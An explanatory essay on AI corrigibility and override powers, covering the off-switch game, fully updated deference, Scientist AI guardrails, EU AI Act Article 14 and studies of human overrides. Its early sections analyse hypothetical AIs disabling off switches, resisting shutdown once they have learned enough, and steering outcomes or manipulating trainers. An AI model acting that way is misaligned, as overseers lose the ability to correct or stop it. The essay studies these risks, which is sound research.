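In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the example above, a robot that is 70% sure its action is good has an expected value of 7 if it expects to learn the truth after disabling the switch. That is the same as waiting for a human who never errs, and more than the 6 it would expect from waiting for one who errs 10% of the time.

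The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this as the *problem of fully updated deference*, in response to the approach of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips at all.

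The argument starts with a machine that is unsure which of several goals is right and defers to people because their behaviour shows which goal they have in mind. But once it has learned all it can from watching them, it could pursue the goal it has settled on and would have no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before then. Designers might try to give it uncertainty that it cannot resolve by watching people, but then it would learn nothing from a decision to shut it down either, so it would have no reason to obey.

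Some people doubt that this is a strong objection to giving machines uncertain goals. If the right goal is among those the machine considers, and it learns correctly, it will end up doing what people want, and its refusal to defer will do little harm. The objection matters if the designers left the right goal out. The machine could then become confident in a wrong one, and people would need an override that worked however confident it was.

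### From an agent's preferences to a predictor's beliefs

People may be unable to correct a predictor even though it is designed to have no goals and so gains nothing by disabling an override switch. *Corrigibility* uses the word in its title broadly, to include helping people work out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes. A predictor could fall short of that standard without resisting anyone, if its errors also led it to discount the people who pointed them out.

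A predictor likewise responds less to objections as it grows more certain. The toxicologist's objection would lower an estimate of 99.99% only to about 99.9%. That small change is correct if the predictor has good grounds for its confidence, but it would discount her objection just as heavily if its confidence came from a fault.

Suppose none of the theories the predictor can represent includes the way a drug harms the liver. The predictor will then treat toxicologists who have noticed the harm as unreliable, and their correct objections will lead it to give less weight to their later ones. Enough evidence should eventually correct an ideal Scientist AI, but there is no such assurance for a neural network that only approximates one.

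Two parts of the argument carry over less well. In the off-switch game, the robot gains by waiting because the human knows what is good for her. The toxicologist has similar authority over how much risk she will accept, but not over whether the drug damages livers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could lack a crucial fact that she has, but a predictor's overseers may or may not have such private information.

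Switching a robot off also has a known result in these models, whatever is wrong with the robot. Forcing a probability from 98% to 5% has no such guarantee, because 5% may be further from the truth. The closest equivalent of the off switch is to withdraw the predictor's answer or refuse to act on it, and people can do either without knowing the right probability. Carey's argument therefore supports a decision override more directly than a belief override. Supporters of belief overrides also have to show that forcing beliefs is the only way to remove some faults.

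### Feedback on every proposition

One alignment researcher has argued for an override that always works, and proposes giving trainers a "complete" feedback interface. Trainers can usually correct only some of the propositions a system uses. If they train a predictor on liver readings, they can tell it what the readings were. The predictor then adjusts its latent propositions, such as whether a drug blocks a certain enzyme, only as far as this helps it predict the readings. With complete feedback, trainers could correct the latent propositions too.

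The proposal uses *logical induction*, a mathematical model of reasoning in which programs called traders bet on propositions. The market price of a proposition serves as its probability, and traders gain influence when their bets pay off. Under complete feedback, the trainer can add any trader to the market. She could cancel a harmful trader's influence by adding one that makes exactly the opposite bets.

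The argument for an override that always works is that partial feedback cannot rule out some harmful hypotheses, however much data the trainer supplies. A system that learns only from rewards can never get evidence against the hypothesis that whatever produces reward is good, including seizing control of the reward signal or manipulating the people who provide it. Similarly, a predictor might learn to report what its examiners would conclude instead of what is true, a problem that research on *eliciting latent knowledge* addresses. Both policies give the same answer on every question that the examiners answer correctly. The likelihood ratio between them on these questions is therefore 1, and adding more such questions does not help the trainer tell which policy the predictor has learned.

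A trainer who could reach the latent propositions could act against the bad policy directly, but only if she knew it existed. The proposer accepts this limit and calls complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The system would also have to learn to distrust feedback it obtained by manipulating the trainer. The idea is still informal, and the proposer agreed with a reader who wanted the mathematics spelled out.

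Another researcher objected that if an edit to a belief increases a system's errors, further training to reduce those errors may bypass the edit. For example, the company might force the predictor to treat the drug as unsafe while continuing to train it on liver readings that are all normal. The predictor could regain its accuracy by forming a substitute concept, such as "produces abnormal readings", and using that for its other predictions. When asked, it would still give a 5% chance that the drug is safe, but the forced belief would no longer affect anything else.

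The critic also thought that corrigibility mainly concerns a system's goals, and that the power to make a system believe the sky is green was an odd example of it. The proposer replied that beliefs resemble decisions because they affect the world once people act on them. Users can also turn a predictor into something like an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal.

The two came closer to agreeing about self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted predictor forecasts that a bank is about to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it forecasts that the bank is sound, they may leave their money in the bank. Either forecast would prove accurate, so training for accuracy does not favor one over the other. The critic did not object to a human choosing between such forecasts, since the choice would not work against the training.

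In such cases, a belief override could prevent great harm without reducing accuracy. But the drug's effect on the liver doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. For ordinary facts like this, the proposer's reply explains why overseers should care about a predictor's beliefs but doesn't show that a forced correction would last.

### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives people a legal power to override systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and policing. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers don't have to persuade the system or prove that it is wrong. The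 Act qualifies the providers' duties with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns outputs, so a decision override would satisfy it. It doesn't require providers to let an overseer change the probabilities inside a model. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Carey gives a similar reason for a shutdown button, which is meant for cases in which the other safeguards have failed.

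These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

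The Act also recognises that people may not use the power they have. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and setting cause the bias.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some law enforcement and border uses are exempt. The rule works like a one-way veto, because either person can block action by declining to confirm.

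## The case for correcting the evidence or the decision and leaving the belief alone

If a predictor gives a drug a 98% chance of being safe, the company can still postpone the trial or order new liver tests without overriding that estimate. People who hold the third position think these two powers are enough. Overseers should have full authority over what to do and what data to supply, but should never set the probability themselves.

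Part of the argument is that people have authority over how much risk patients should run, but not over whether the drug damages livers. An overseer who postpones the trial only has to think the risk isn't worth taking. If she instead replaces the AI's estimate with 5%, she is claiming to know how probable the damage is.

The Scientist AI is the most detailed design along these lines, though LawZero is still building it.

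### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor can become more accurate by learning about the world or by making the world fit its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. To keep a predictor from learning to do this, the designers require *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward or penalise the predictor for what its answers cause.

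In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out scoring a predictor on whether its answers led, or were expected to lead, to good results. Training therefore depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior that favours simpler theories. Developers also have to use the fixed data to choose between versions of the predictor. They may not deploy several and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often, because a version could make its forecasts come true by influencing events.

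The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can ask how probable an event would be if the system gave a certain answer, and correct the estimate if it differs from the posterior, but they must not reward the system for making the event happen. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

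Bengio and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The predictor publishes a probability of "up" between 25% and 75%, and that becomes the true probability. A predictor with a goal could steer the number to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the number was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Exchanging up and down turns this into a predictor that steers to −10. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the two predictors alike, so it can't favour +10 over −10. The symmetry doesn't prevent steering to zero, because exchanging up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

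People can add anything they observe after deployment to the dataset for a later training run. If the company gives the drug to patients and measures their livers, the next predictor will learn from the readings.

### When overseers correct the answers they dislike

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss forced corrections, but their requirement seems to rule out some of them. One of their examples, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, shows why. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If it had a 1% chance of making each mistake, independently of the others, the chance of making them all would be 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their safety theorem does not assume independence.

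Suppose the company notices that users leave when the predictor blocks a reply, and each time retrains it to give a lower harm estimate. These corrections all push in the same direction, for a reason unrelated to whether the replies were harmful. After enough of them, it would no longer take a coincidence for the predictor to make 10,000 mistakes in a row. The company would in effect be rewarding the predictor for keeping users, which violates consequence-invariance. Staff who raised the harm estimates to frighten users into seeing a doctor would have good intentions, but they would also be training the predictor on the effects of its answers.

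Under the safety theorem, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *R* × *C*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion, the chance would be at most one in 100 million with a *C* of 10, and at most one in a thousand with a *C* of a million. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can yet calculate *R* or *C* directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that depends on consequences. Retraining the predictor on answers that people disliked would add such a signal and remove that reason to expect a small *C*.

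A toxicologist who trains the predictor to output 5% because she believes that number is correct isn't rewarding any outcome, so she might not violate consequence-invariance. But she would violate a separate requirement, that training should aim only at the posterior. Factual corrections are also hard to keep free of preferences about outcomes. If the company reviews only the predictions that delay its trials, its corrections will tend to reduce delays, even if every reviewer is honest. The company could avoid retraining by having the surrounding code replace the number, but users would get a probability that the predictor never calculated.

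### What the scaffold releases

In the Scientist AI, people's preferences about consequences belong in the *scaffold*, the code outside the predictor that selects the queries to send it and the outputs to release. Bengio and colleagues require these choices to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

The scaffold includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would add too much risk, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. The guardrail can't change the answer itself. People define the harm and choose the threshold.

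In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". LawZero doesn't give a threshold or the risk of harm without the answer. Suppose the risk without the answer is 1%, and the guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm.

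- Odds of harm if the system releases the answer: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- Odds of harm if it withholds the answer: 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101
- Ratio: about 42, far above the limit of 2

The formal rule compares logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to using this ratio. It can give strange results. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, because that triples the odds, but release one that raised the risk from 30% to 40%, because that multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. Bengio and colleagues limit the first problem by treating every probability below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. A separate limit on the absolute increase in risk would deal with the second problem.

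Small risks can also add up. A user could split the toxin question into ten parts, with each answer multiplying the odds of harm by 1.5. Every answer would pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 58. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series. If ten equally risky answers could together at most double the odds, each could multiply them by at most 1.07.

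The scaffold can also handle self-fulfilling forecasts like the one about the bank, which was one of the best cases for overriding beliefs. If a forecast of a 5% chance of failure and a forecast of 90% would each be accurate once published, the scaffold can publish 5% under an explicit rule that prefers the less harmful of two consistent forecasts. People can then choose the better outcome without changing what the predictor believes would happen in either case.

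### Disputing the harm estimate

Suppose the operator of the toxin system thinks the predictor's estimate of 30% is too high, because the user is a licensed laboratory developing an antidote. She can add the licence to the query. If the predictor then lowers its estimate to 1.5%, and the risk without the answer is still 1%, releasing the answer multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and the guardrail lets it through. But the predictor may assign some probability to the licence being forged and lower its estimate only to 20%. The ratio is then about 25, so the answer stays blocked, and under a one-way veto she can't override the block.

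Now suppose the estimate is 1.5% and she thinks it is too low, because she has just heard that someone stole the laboratory's passwords. She can withhold the answer at once, without waiting for the predictor's estimate to change, and enter the report of the theft afterwards.

The Scientist AI papers don't discuss such an operator, but an older argument for caution suggests treating the two cases differently. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes that an AI should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. A system that wrongly counts a theory as plausible may reject a harmless action, but one that overlooks a plausible theory may confidently approve a catastrophic action, which Bengio considers much more serious.

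Wrongly approving a blocked action is a more serious error than wrongly vetoing an action. An operator's veto in effect adds a theory to the list, which makes the system too cautious if she is wrong, while her approval of a blocked action removes one.

In the drug example, the average risk is 2%, which would pass a 5% limit. All of that risk comes from theories that together have 4% of the weight and give the drug a 50% chance of being unsafe. Bengio's rule instead multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, and compares each result with a threshold separately. If one theory has the whole 4%, the result is 0.04 × 0.5 = 2%, and a threshold of 1% would stop the trial. If four theories have 1% each, each result is only 0.5% and the trial goes ahead, although the total risk is the same. So how cautious the rule is depends on how the system divides up its theories.

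With a one-way veto, a dangerous answer also gets out only if both the guardrail and the operator miss it. If each independently misses one dangerous request in ten, both will miss one in 100. If approval from either were enough, 19 in 100 would get through. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same requests. The veto also protects against corruption, because an operator who can only refuse can't be bribed or deceived into releasing the toxin recipe after the guardrail has blocked it.

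People can still permit what the guardrail has blocked, but only by changing its rules. Raising the limit on the odds from 2 to 50 would release the original toxin answer, along with every other answer whose ratio is below 50. Whoever approves that change has to defend it for all those cases. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal lets the guardrail refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. If those people could approve individual cases, the veto would no longer be one-way. A strict one-way veto may also conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to reverse an output, presumably including a refusal.

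### What refusing costs

All this assumes that refusing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that their guardrail is meant for settings where withholding an answer leads to inaction and inaction is the cautious option. Where inaction isn't cautious, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an AI agent needs a safe action to fall back on. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking a guardrail whether steering left would keep a car from hitting a child. If the guardrail rejected every manoeuvre as too risky, the car would keep heading for the child.

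Postponing a drug trial can also lead to deaths. Suppose 100 patients have a fatal disease, and the drug would save 10 of them if it is safe for the liver but cause 20 deaths if it isn't. After the toxicologist's objection, the probability that it is safe is 84%. Going ahead would save 5.2 lives on average (0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20), so a veto would lead to about five more deaths. The toxicologist may be right to worry about liver damage, but both choices put lives at risk. Overseers have to compare the two risks, and a one-way veto would prevent them from doing so properly.

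Vetoes also accumulate. If ten officials can each stop a project, and each wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones independently of the others, about 40% of harmless projects will not go ahead. These mistakes are hard to notice. When officials wrongly block a drug, for example, the patients who never received it don't appear in its safety records. An organisation could limit the damage by letting vetoes expire unless somebody renews them, or by requiring anyone who vetoes a project to say what evidence would change their mind.

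### If the predictor gives people too little weight

Supporters of belief overrides object that correcting the evidence may barely change the answer if the predictor gives little weight to the people who supply the evidence. This could happen with the Scientist AI, which treats flat-Earth claims mainly as information about the people who make them and might treat a correct warning from toxicologists the same way.

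But overseers can supply measurements as well as opinions. Suppose a laboratory test is positive for 90% of drugs that damage the liver and 5% of drugs that don't. A positive result is 18 times as probable if the drug is unsafe as if it is safe. The table gives the probability that the drug is safe, depending on how the predictor interprets the toxicologist's objection. These probabilities hold if the predictor interprets the test correctly and repeated results are independent.

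| The predictor treats her objection as | Before the test | After one positive result | After two positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against safety (ratio of 9) | 84% | 23% | 2% |
| Irrelevant | 98% | 73% | 13% |
| Evidence for safety (ratio of 9) | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

Even in the last row, a third positive result would lower the probability to 7%. The predictor might also help choose the test. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system suggest the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and that people then carry them out.

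If the first patients are due next week and the test takes a month, the company can postpone the trial until it has the result. Meanwhile, the scaffold could withhold the 98% or release it with a note of the objection, so that nobody else relies on it without knowing it is disputed.

The case for overriding the belief directly is strongest when a fault also makes the predictor misread measurements, because new data may not help. But forcing one answer to 5% doesn't repair the fault, which may affect other drugs that nobody has questioned. The company might do better to stop using the predictor for questions about liver safety until it can train a replacement.

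### Who controls the data

Someone who can't set a probability directly may still be able to get the one she wants by choosing which data to enter. Suppose 10% of liver readings are abnormal if a drug is unsafe and 1% if it is safe. A company has 100 readings, of which ten are abnormal. The full set is almost two million times as probable if the drug is unsafe as if it is safe. But if the company enters only the 90 normal readings, all of them genuine, that smaller set is about 5,300 times as probable if the drug is safe.

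Bengio and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. In their 2026 analysis, they assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident. However, their model includes the process that determines which facts enter the dataset. If an ideal predictor had evidence that the company tested 100 patients but received only 90 readings, it could therefore assign a higher probability to the readings having been selected. Without evidence that the other ten patients existed, it would have much less basis for doing so.

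A lie is less dangerous if the system records only that somebody said it. But a single false measurement, entered as an observed fact, can force a probability to zero. Anyone with permission to enter facts therefore has almost as much power as someone who can override beliefs, and an organisation would have to guard that permission just as carefully.

Correcting the evidence still has an advantage, because an auditor can compare a liver reading with the laboratory's notebook, and developers can remove a false reading before the next training run. If someone has instead replaced the predictor's probability with 5%, the auditor may have nothing to compare that number with. Missing readings are harder to find than false ones, so auditors would also need to know which tests the company ran.

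### Judging a decision without the predictor

The power to override a decision is of little use to people who can judge the decision only by consulting the predictor. Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the software that runs a power grid. The predictor serving as a guardrail estimates a 0.1% risk of a blackout, and nobody on duty understands the code. The supervisor can refuse the change, but she has no more reason to refuse it than she had to refuse the last hundred, which looked the same.

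The Scientist AI could give her statements to check. Its *Explainer* component proposes statements that bear on an answer, and the predictor assigns each a probability. For example, the low risk estimate might depend on the statement that a backup controller will take over if the main one fails. She may be able to test the controller even if she can't follow the code. If the controller fails the test, she can veto the change and enter the result as evidence. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that sounded plausible but didn't support its conclusion would contain inconsistent probabilities, which training would penalise. They concede that the network might still have beliefs that it can't express in such statements.

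The explanation also depends on the predictor she wants to check. If the predictor doesn't account for the two controllers sharing a power supply, the explanation won't mention it. She needs some protection that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as trying the change on an isolated part of the grid or being able to undo it within minutes. A second predictor could also help, if other people built it from different data. Without such protection, the veto protects her only if she is willing to refuse changes she has no specific objection to.

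## Do human overrides lower accuracy in practice?

In studies by economists, most radiologists and judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, though a minority did better. How much accuracy people lose or gain depends on what they know that the algorithm doesn't and how well they combine that knowledge with its answer.

Studies of people and algorithms make several comparisons that are easy to confuse. For example, doctors might get 70% of diagnoses right on their own, an AI 85%, and doctors who see the AI's answer before giving their own 78%. Seeing the AI's answer would then raise the doctors' accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI. But letting doctors depart from that answer would lower accuracy by 7 points compared with always following the AI.

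### People against formulas

The oldest evidence compares people with formulas but doesn't test overrides. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. This is consistent with Meehl's summary, in which hardly any studies favoured the clinicians, if many studies ended close to a tie.

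An average advantage of 10% doesn't show what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer first. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* argues that research treating clinicians and statistical rules as rivals is hard to apply to medical practice. Many reviews also mix medicine with fields such as finance and education, where people may have quite different information.

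### Radiologists who could see the AI's answer

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how experts use an AI's answer when the final decision is theirs. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Some X-rays came with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays and based its probabilities on the image alone.

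For each condition, the radiologists reported their own probability and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They could copy the AI's answer, move partway towards it or ignore it. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart, which let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

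Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' probability estimates averaged above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with that panel.

The main results cover two broad kinds of abnormality. The AI scored 0.85, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The AI scored higher than 78% of the radiologists.

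Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates did move toward the AI's, narrowing the gap by about 18%. At that rate, a radiologist who would have estimated 60% alone would estimate about 53% after seeing an AI estimate of 20%. Most would have agreed more closely with the panel if they had repeated the AI's estimate.

Ignorance of the AI's record probably doesn't explain this. Before starting, the radiologists saw its performance figures and 50 examples of its output, and they had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

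Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. So they had useful information that the AI lacked, as the broken-leg argument requires. The AI's information did not improve their accuracy on average.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's answer helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its answer, and only rarely to a radiologist who has. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients to show how this can happen.

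| Who decides | Right answers in 600 cases where the AI is confident | Right answers in 400 cases where it is uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 528 | 312 | 840 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's answer | 552 | 288 | 840 |
| AI alone | 582 | 280 | 862 |
| AI for the confident cases, radiologist alone for the rest | 582 | 312 | 894 |

When radiologists see the AI's answer, they give 24 more right answers in the first column and 24 fewer in the second. Dividing the cases between the radiologists and the AI avoids that loss and is more accurate than using the AI alone. But if the AI were confidently wrong about some kind of patient, no radiologist would look at those patients' X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues also count the cost of radiologists' time, which favours automation more than accuracy alone would.

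### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the paper's model, seeing the AI's estimate can leave a person worse off if they treat the two as independent, but not if their only error is underweighting the AI.

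Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which means odds of 1:9. A radiologist notices a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with the condition as in patients without it. The odds become 6:9, or 40%. The AI has noticed the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 40%. Its report gives her no new information, so her estimate should stay at 40%.

If she instead treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again, which gives 36:9, or 80%. If she gives the AI only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, she multiplies by the square root of six, about 2.4, and reaches 62%. If she treats anyone above 50%, either error leads her to treat a patient she should have left alone. The AI's 40% was also an uncertain estimate, the kind that did harm in the experiment.

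If the AI has instead noticed a separate sign, also six times as probable in patients with the condition as in patients without it, the right answer is 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight reaches 62%, which is too low but better than the 40% she started with.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), by another team, provides some support for the underweighting. In its experiment, people gave too little weight to an AI recommendation when they updated their beliefs. The paper also finds similar patterns in the radiologists' data, but because it reuses those data, the comparison is less independent than a new trial would be.

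These errors matter for belief overrides because a toxicologist who replaces 98% with 5% has to combine the predictor's evidence with her own. The radiologists did the same kind of task badly, even though they were working in their own field and some earned bonuses for accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues find that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist working with the AI if radiologists correctly combined its evidence with their own, so better training might help.

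### A hospital where overrides became rarer

The radiologists in that experiment were reading old X-rays, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read while a hospital system was introducing an AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The AI is designed to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually caused by a clot.

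The radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it found none. They rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good tool, or that they had stopped checking it. Which is true depends on how many of the flags were false. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show an embolism and the AI finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 900 scans, it produces 27 false flags, which is 23% of all its flags. Radiologists who reject only 12% of flags must then be accepting at least 13 of the 27 false ones. But if the AI wrongly flags just 1% of the other scans, only 9% of its flags are false, and rejecting 12% is slightly more than necessary. We can't tell which case applies from how often radiologists agree with the AI.

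Patient mortality did not change, although the number of scans rose by 16%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI improved the workflow without making outcomes worse. The result is some evidence against a large harm, but mortality depends on much more than the reading of one scan, so accuracy could have risen or fallen modestly without affecting it.

Some of the radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless the two groups saw very different patients, at least one of them must have made many mistakes.

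A one-way veto would have changed this hospital's practice considerably. It would let a radiologist report a clot that the AI missed, but not dismiss one that it flagged. Dismissing a flag is the less cautious choice, but if radiologists could never do so, every patient with a false flag would go on to treatment.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

In many American courts, judges who set bail see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether a defendant may stay free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happens when judges depart from that recommendation. The cases come from one US city and start in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

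Angelova and colleagues find that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than if they had chosen the defendants at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges used relevant private information more and were less likely to overreact to very striking events.

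The percentages count judges, so they don't show how much accuracy the court lost overall. If every judge overrode equally often, overall accuracy would stay the same only if each of the better judges gained nine times as much accuracy as each of the others lost.

One remedy is to let only the better judges override, but the court would have to choose them by their past results, and some judges with good results will just have been lucky. Results are also hard to measure, because the court learns whether a defendant would have misbehaved only if a judge released him.

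Iakovlev and Liang describe the wider evidence as mixed. They cite work on hiring by Hoffman and colleagues, along with the studies of judges and radiologists, as cases where algorithmic recommendations sometimes led people to make less accurate predictions. Bad overrides may persist because of concern for reputation as well as poor judgement. In the mathematical model in Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), less skilled workers sometimes overrule a better algorithm to make their employer think they are skilled.

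Governments nevertheless rely on this kind of discretion as a safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask.

Green doesn't conclude from this that people should follow the algorithms, many of which have high error rates. He wants agencies to justify adopting an algorithm and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A poor record of overrides supports following a predictor only if the predictor is good.

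### Advisers who knew more than the software

The most favourable evidence here for human discretion comes from *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), which studied an advising programme at Georgia State University. Software predicted which students were at risk, and advisers decided how to help them. A randomised trial assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in the programme. Six years after the trial began, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%.

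Schechtman and colleagues examined whether the advisers used information that an algorithm would lack. They compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and test scores. If advisers chose among these students without knowing anything else about them, and their help had no effect, their choices should be unrelated to how the students later did. A relationship suggests that the advisers may have known something more.

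They found such relationships for five of the 20 kinds of help that advisers recorded, which included correcting a schedule and sending a student to a careers counsellor. They estimated from this that about two in three of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on context that an algorithm would not have had. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which supports this estimate.

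That estimate is tentative, because help that worked would be related to later results even if advisers had handed it out at random. Schechtman and colleagues accept that passing their test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, and they show that records like these can't prove expertise on their own. They also didn't have the software's past risk scores, so they couldn't check whether advisers were right when they departed from a score. Of the 11 institutions in the wider trial, Georgia State was the only one where the programme produced significant benefits.

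The study therefore makes it likely that advisers had useful private information, but it doesn't measure how accurate their overrides were. Advisers also have to decide how to help a student, which is a different task from predicting whether he will drop out. An adviser may accept the software's prediction that a student is likely to drop out and still be better than the software at determining whether he needs a loan or a new timetable.

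### Using a person's opinion as an input

People's knowledge may be more useful as an input to a formula than as a reason to override the AI. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's estimate, made from the X-ray and clinical history without seeing the AI's answer. The formula scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Radiologists who had the same information and combined it themselves did not get this benefit. The formula's score may be slightly too high because the researchers fitted it to the panel's verdicts on these cases.

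This is a simple form of evidence correction, in which a rule based on past cases determines how far the radiologist's opinion moves the answer. Iakovlev and Liang report that tools that take human evaluations as an input have been more successful at improving accuracy than tools that give people recommendations.

A rule can also give a person's opinion more weight in some types of cases than in others. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives a method for finding the groups of cases in which a person's opinion is likely to add information that the algorithms don't capture. It tests the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition in reading them. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so any value they added had to come from reading the images better. They might have added more if they had also seen the patients' histories. A company with enough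 past cases could use a similar method to learn which of its toxicologists' objections deserve weight.

Sometimes adding human opinion to a model does not measurably improve its accuracy. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* concerns treatment for people who injure themselves without suicidal intent. Clinicians and a statistical model both predicted which patients would stop. The model was right for 67% of them and the clinicians for 63%, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right for 49%. With the clinicians' predictions added, the model was right for 65%.

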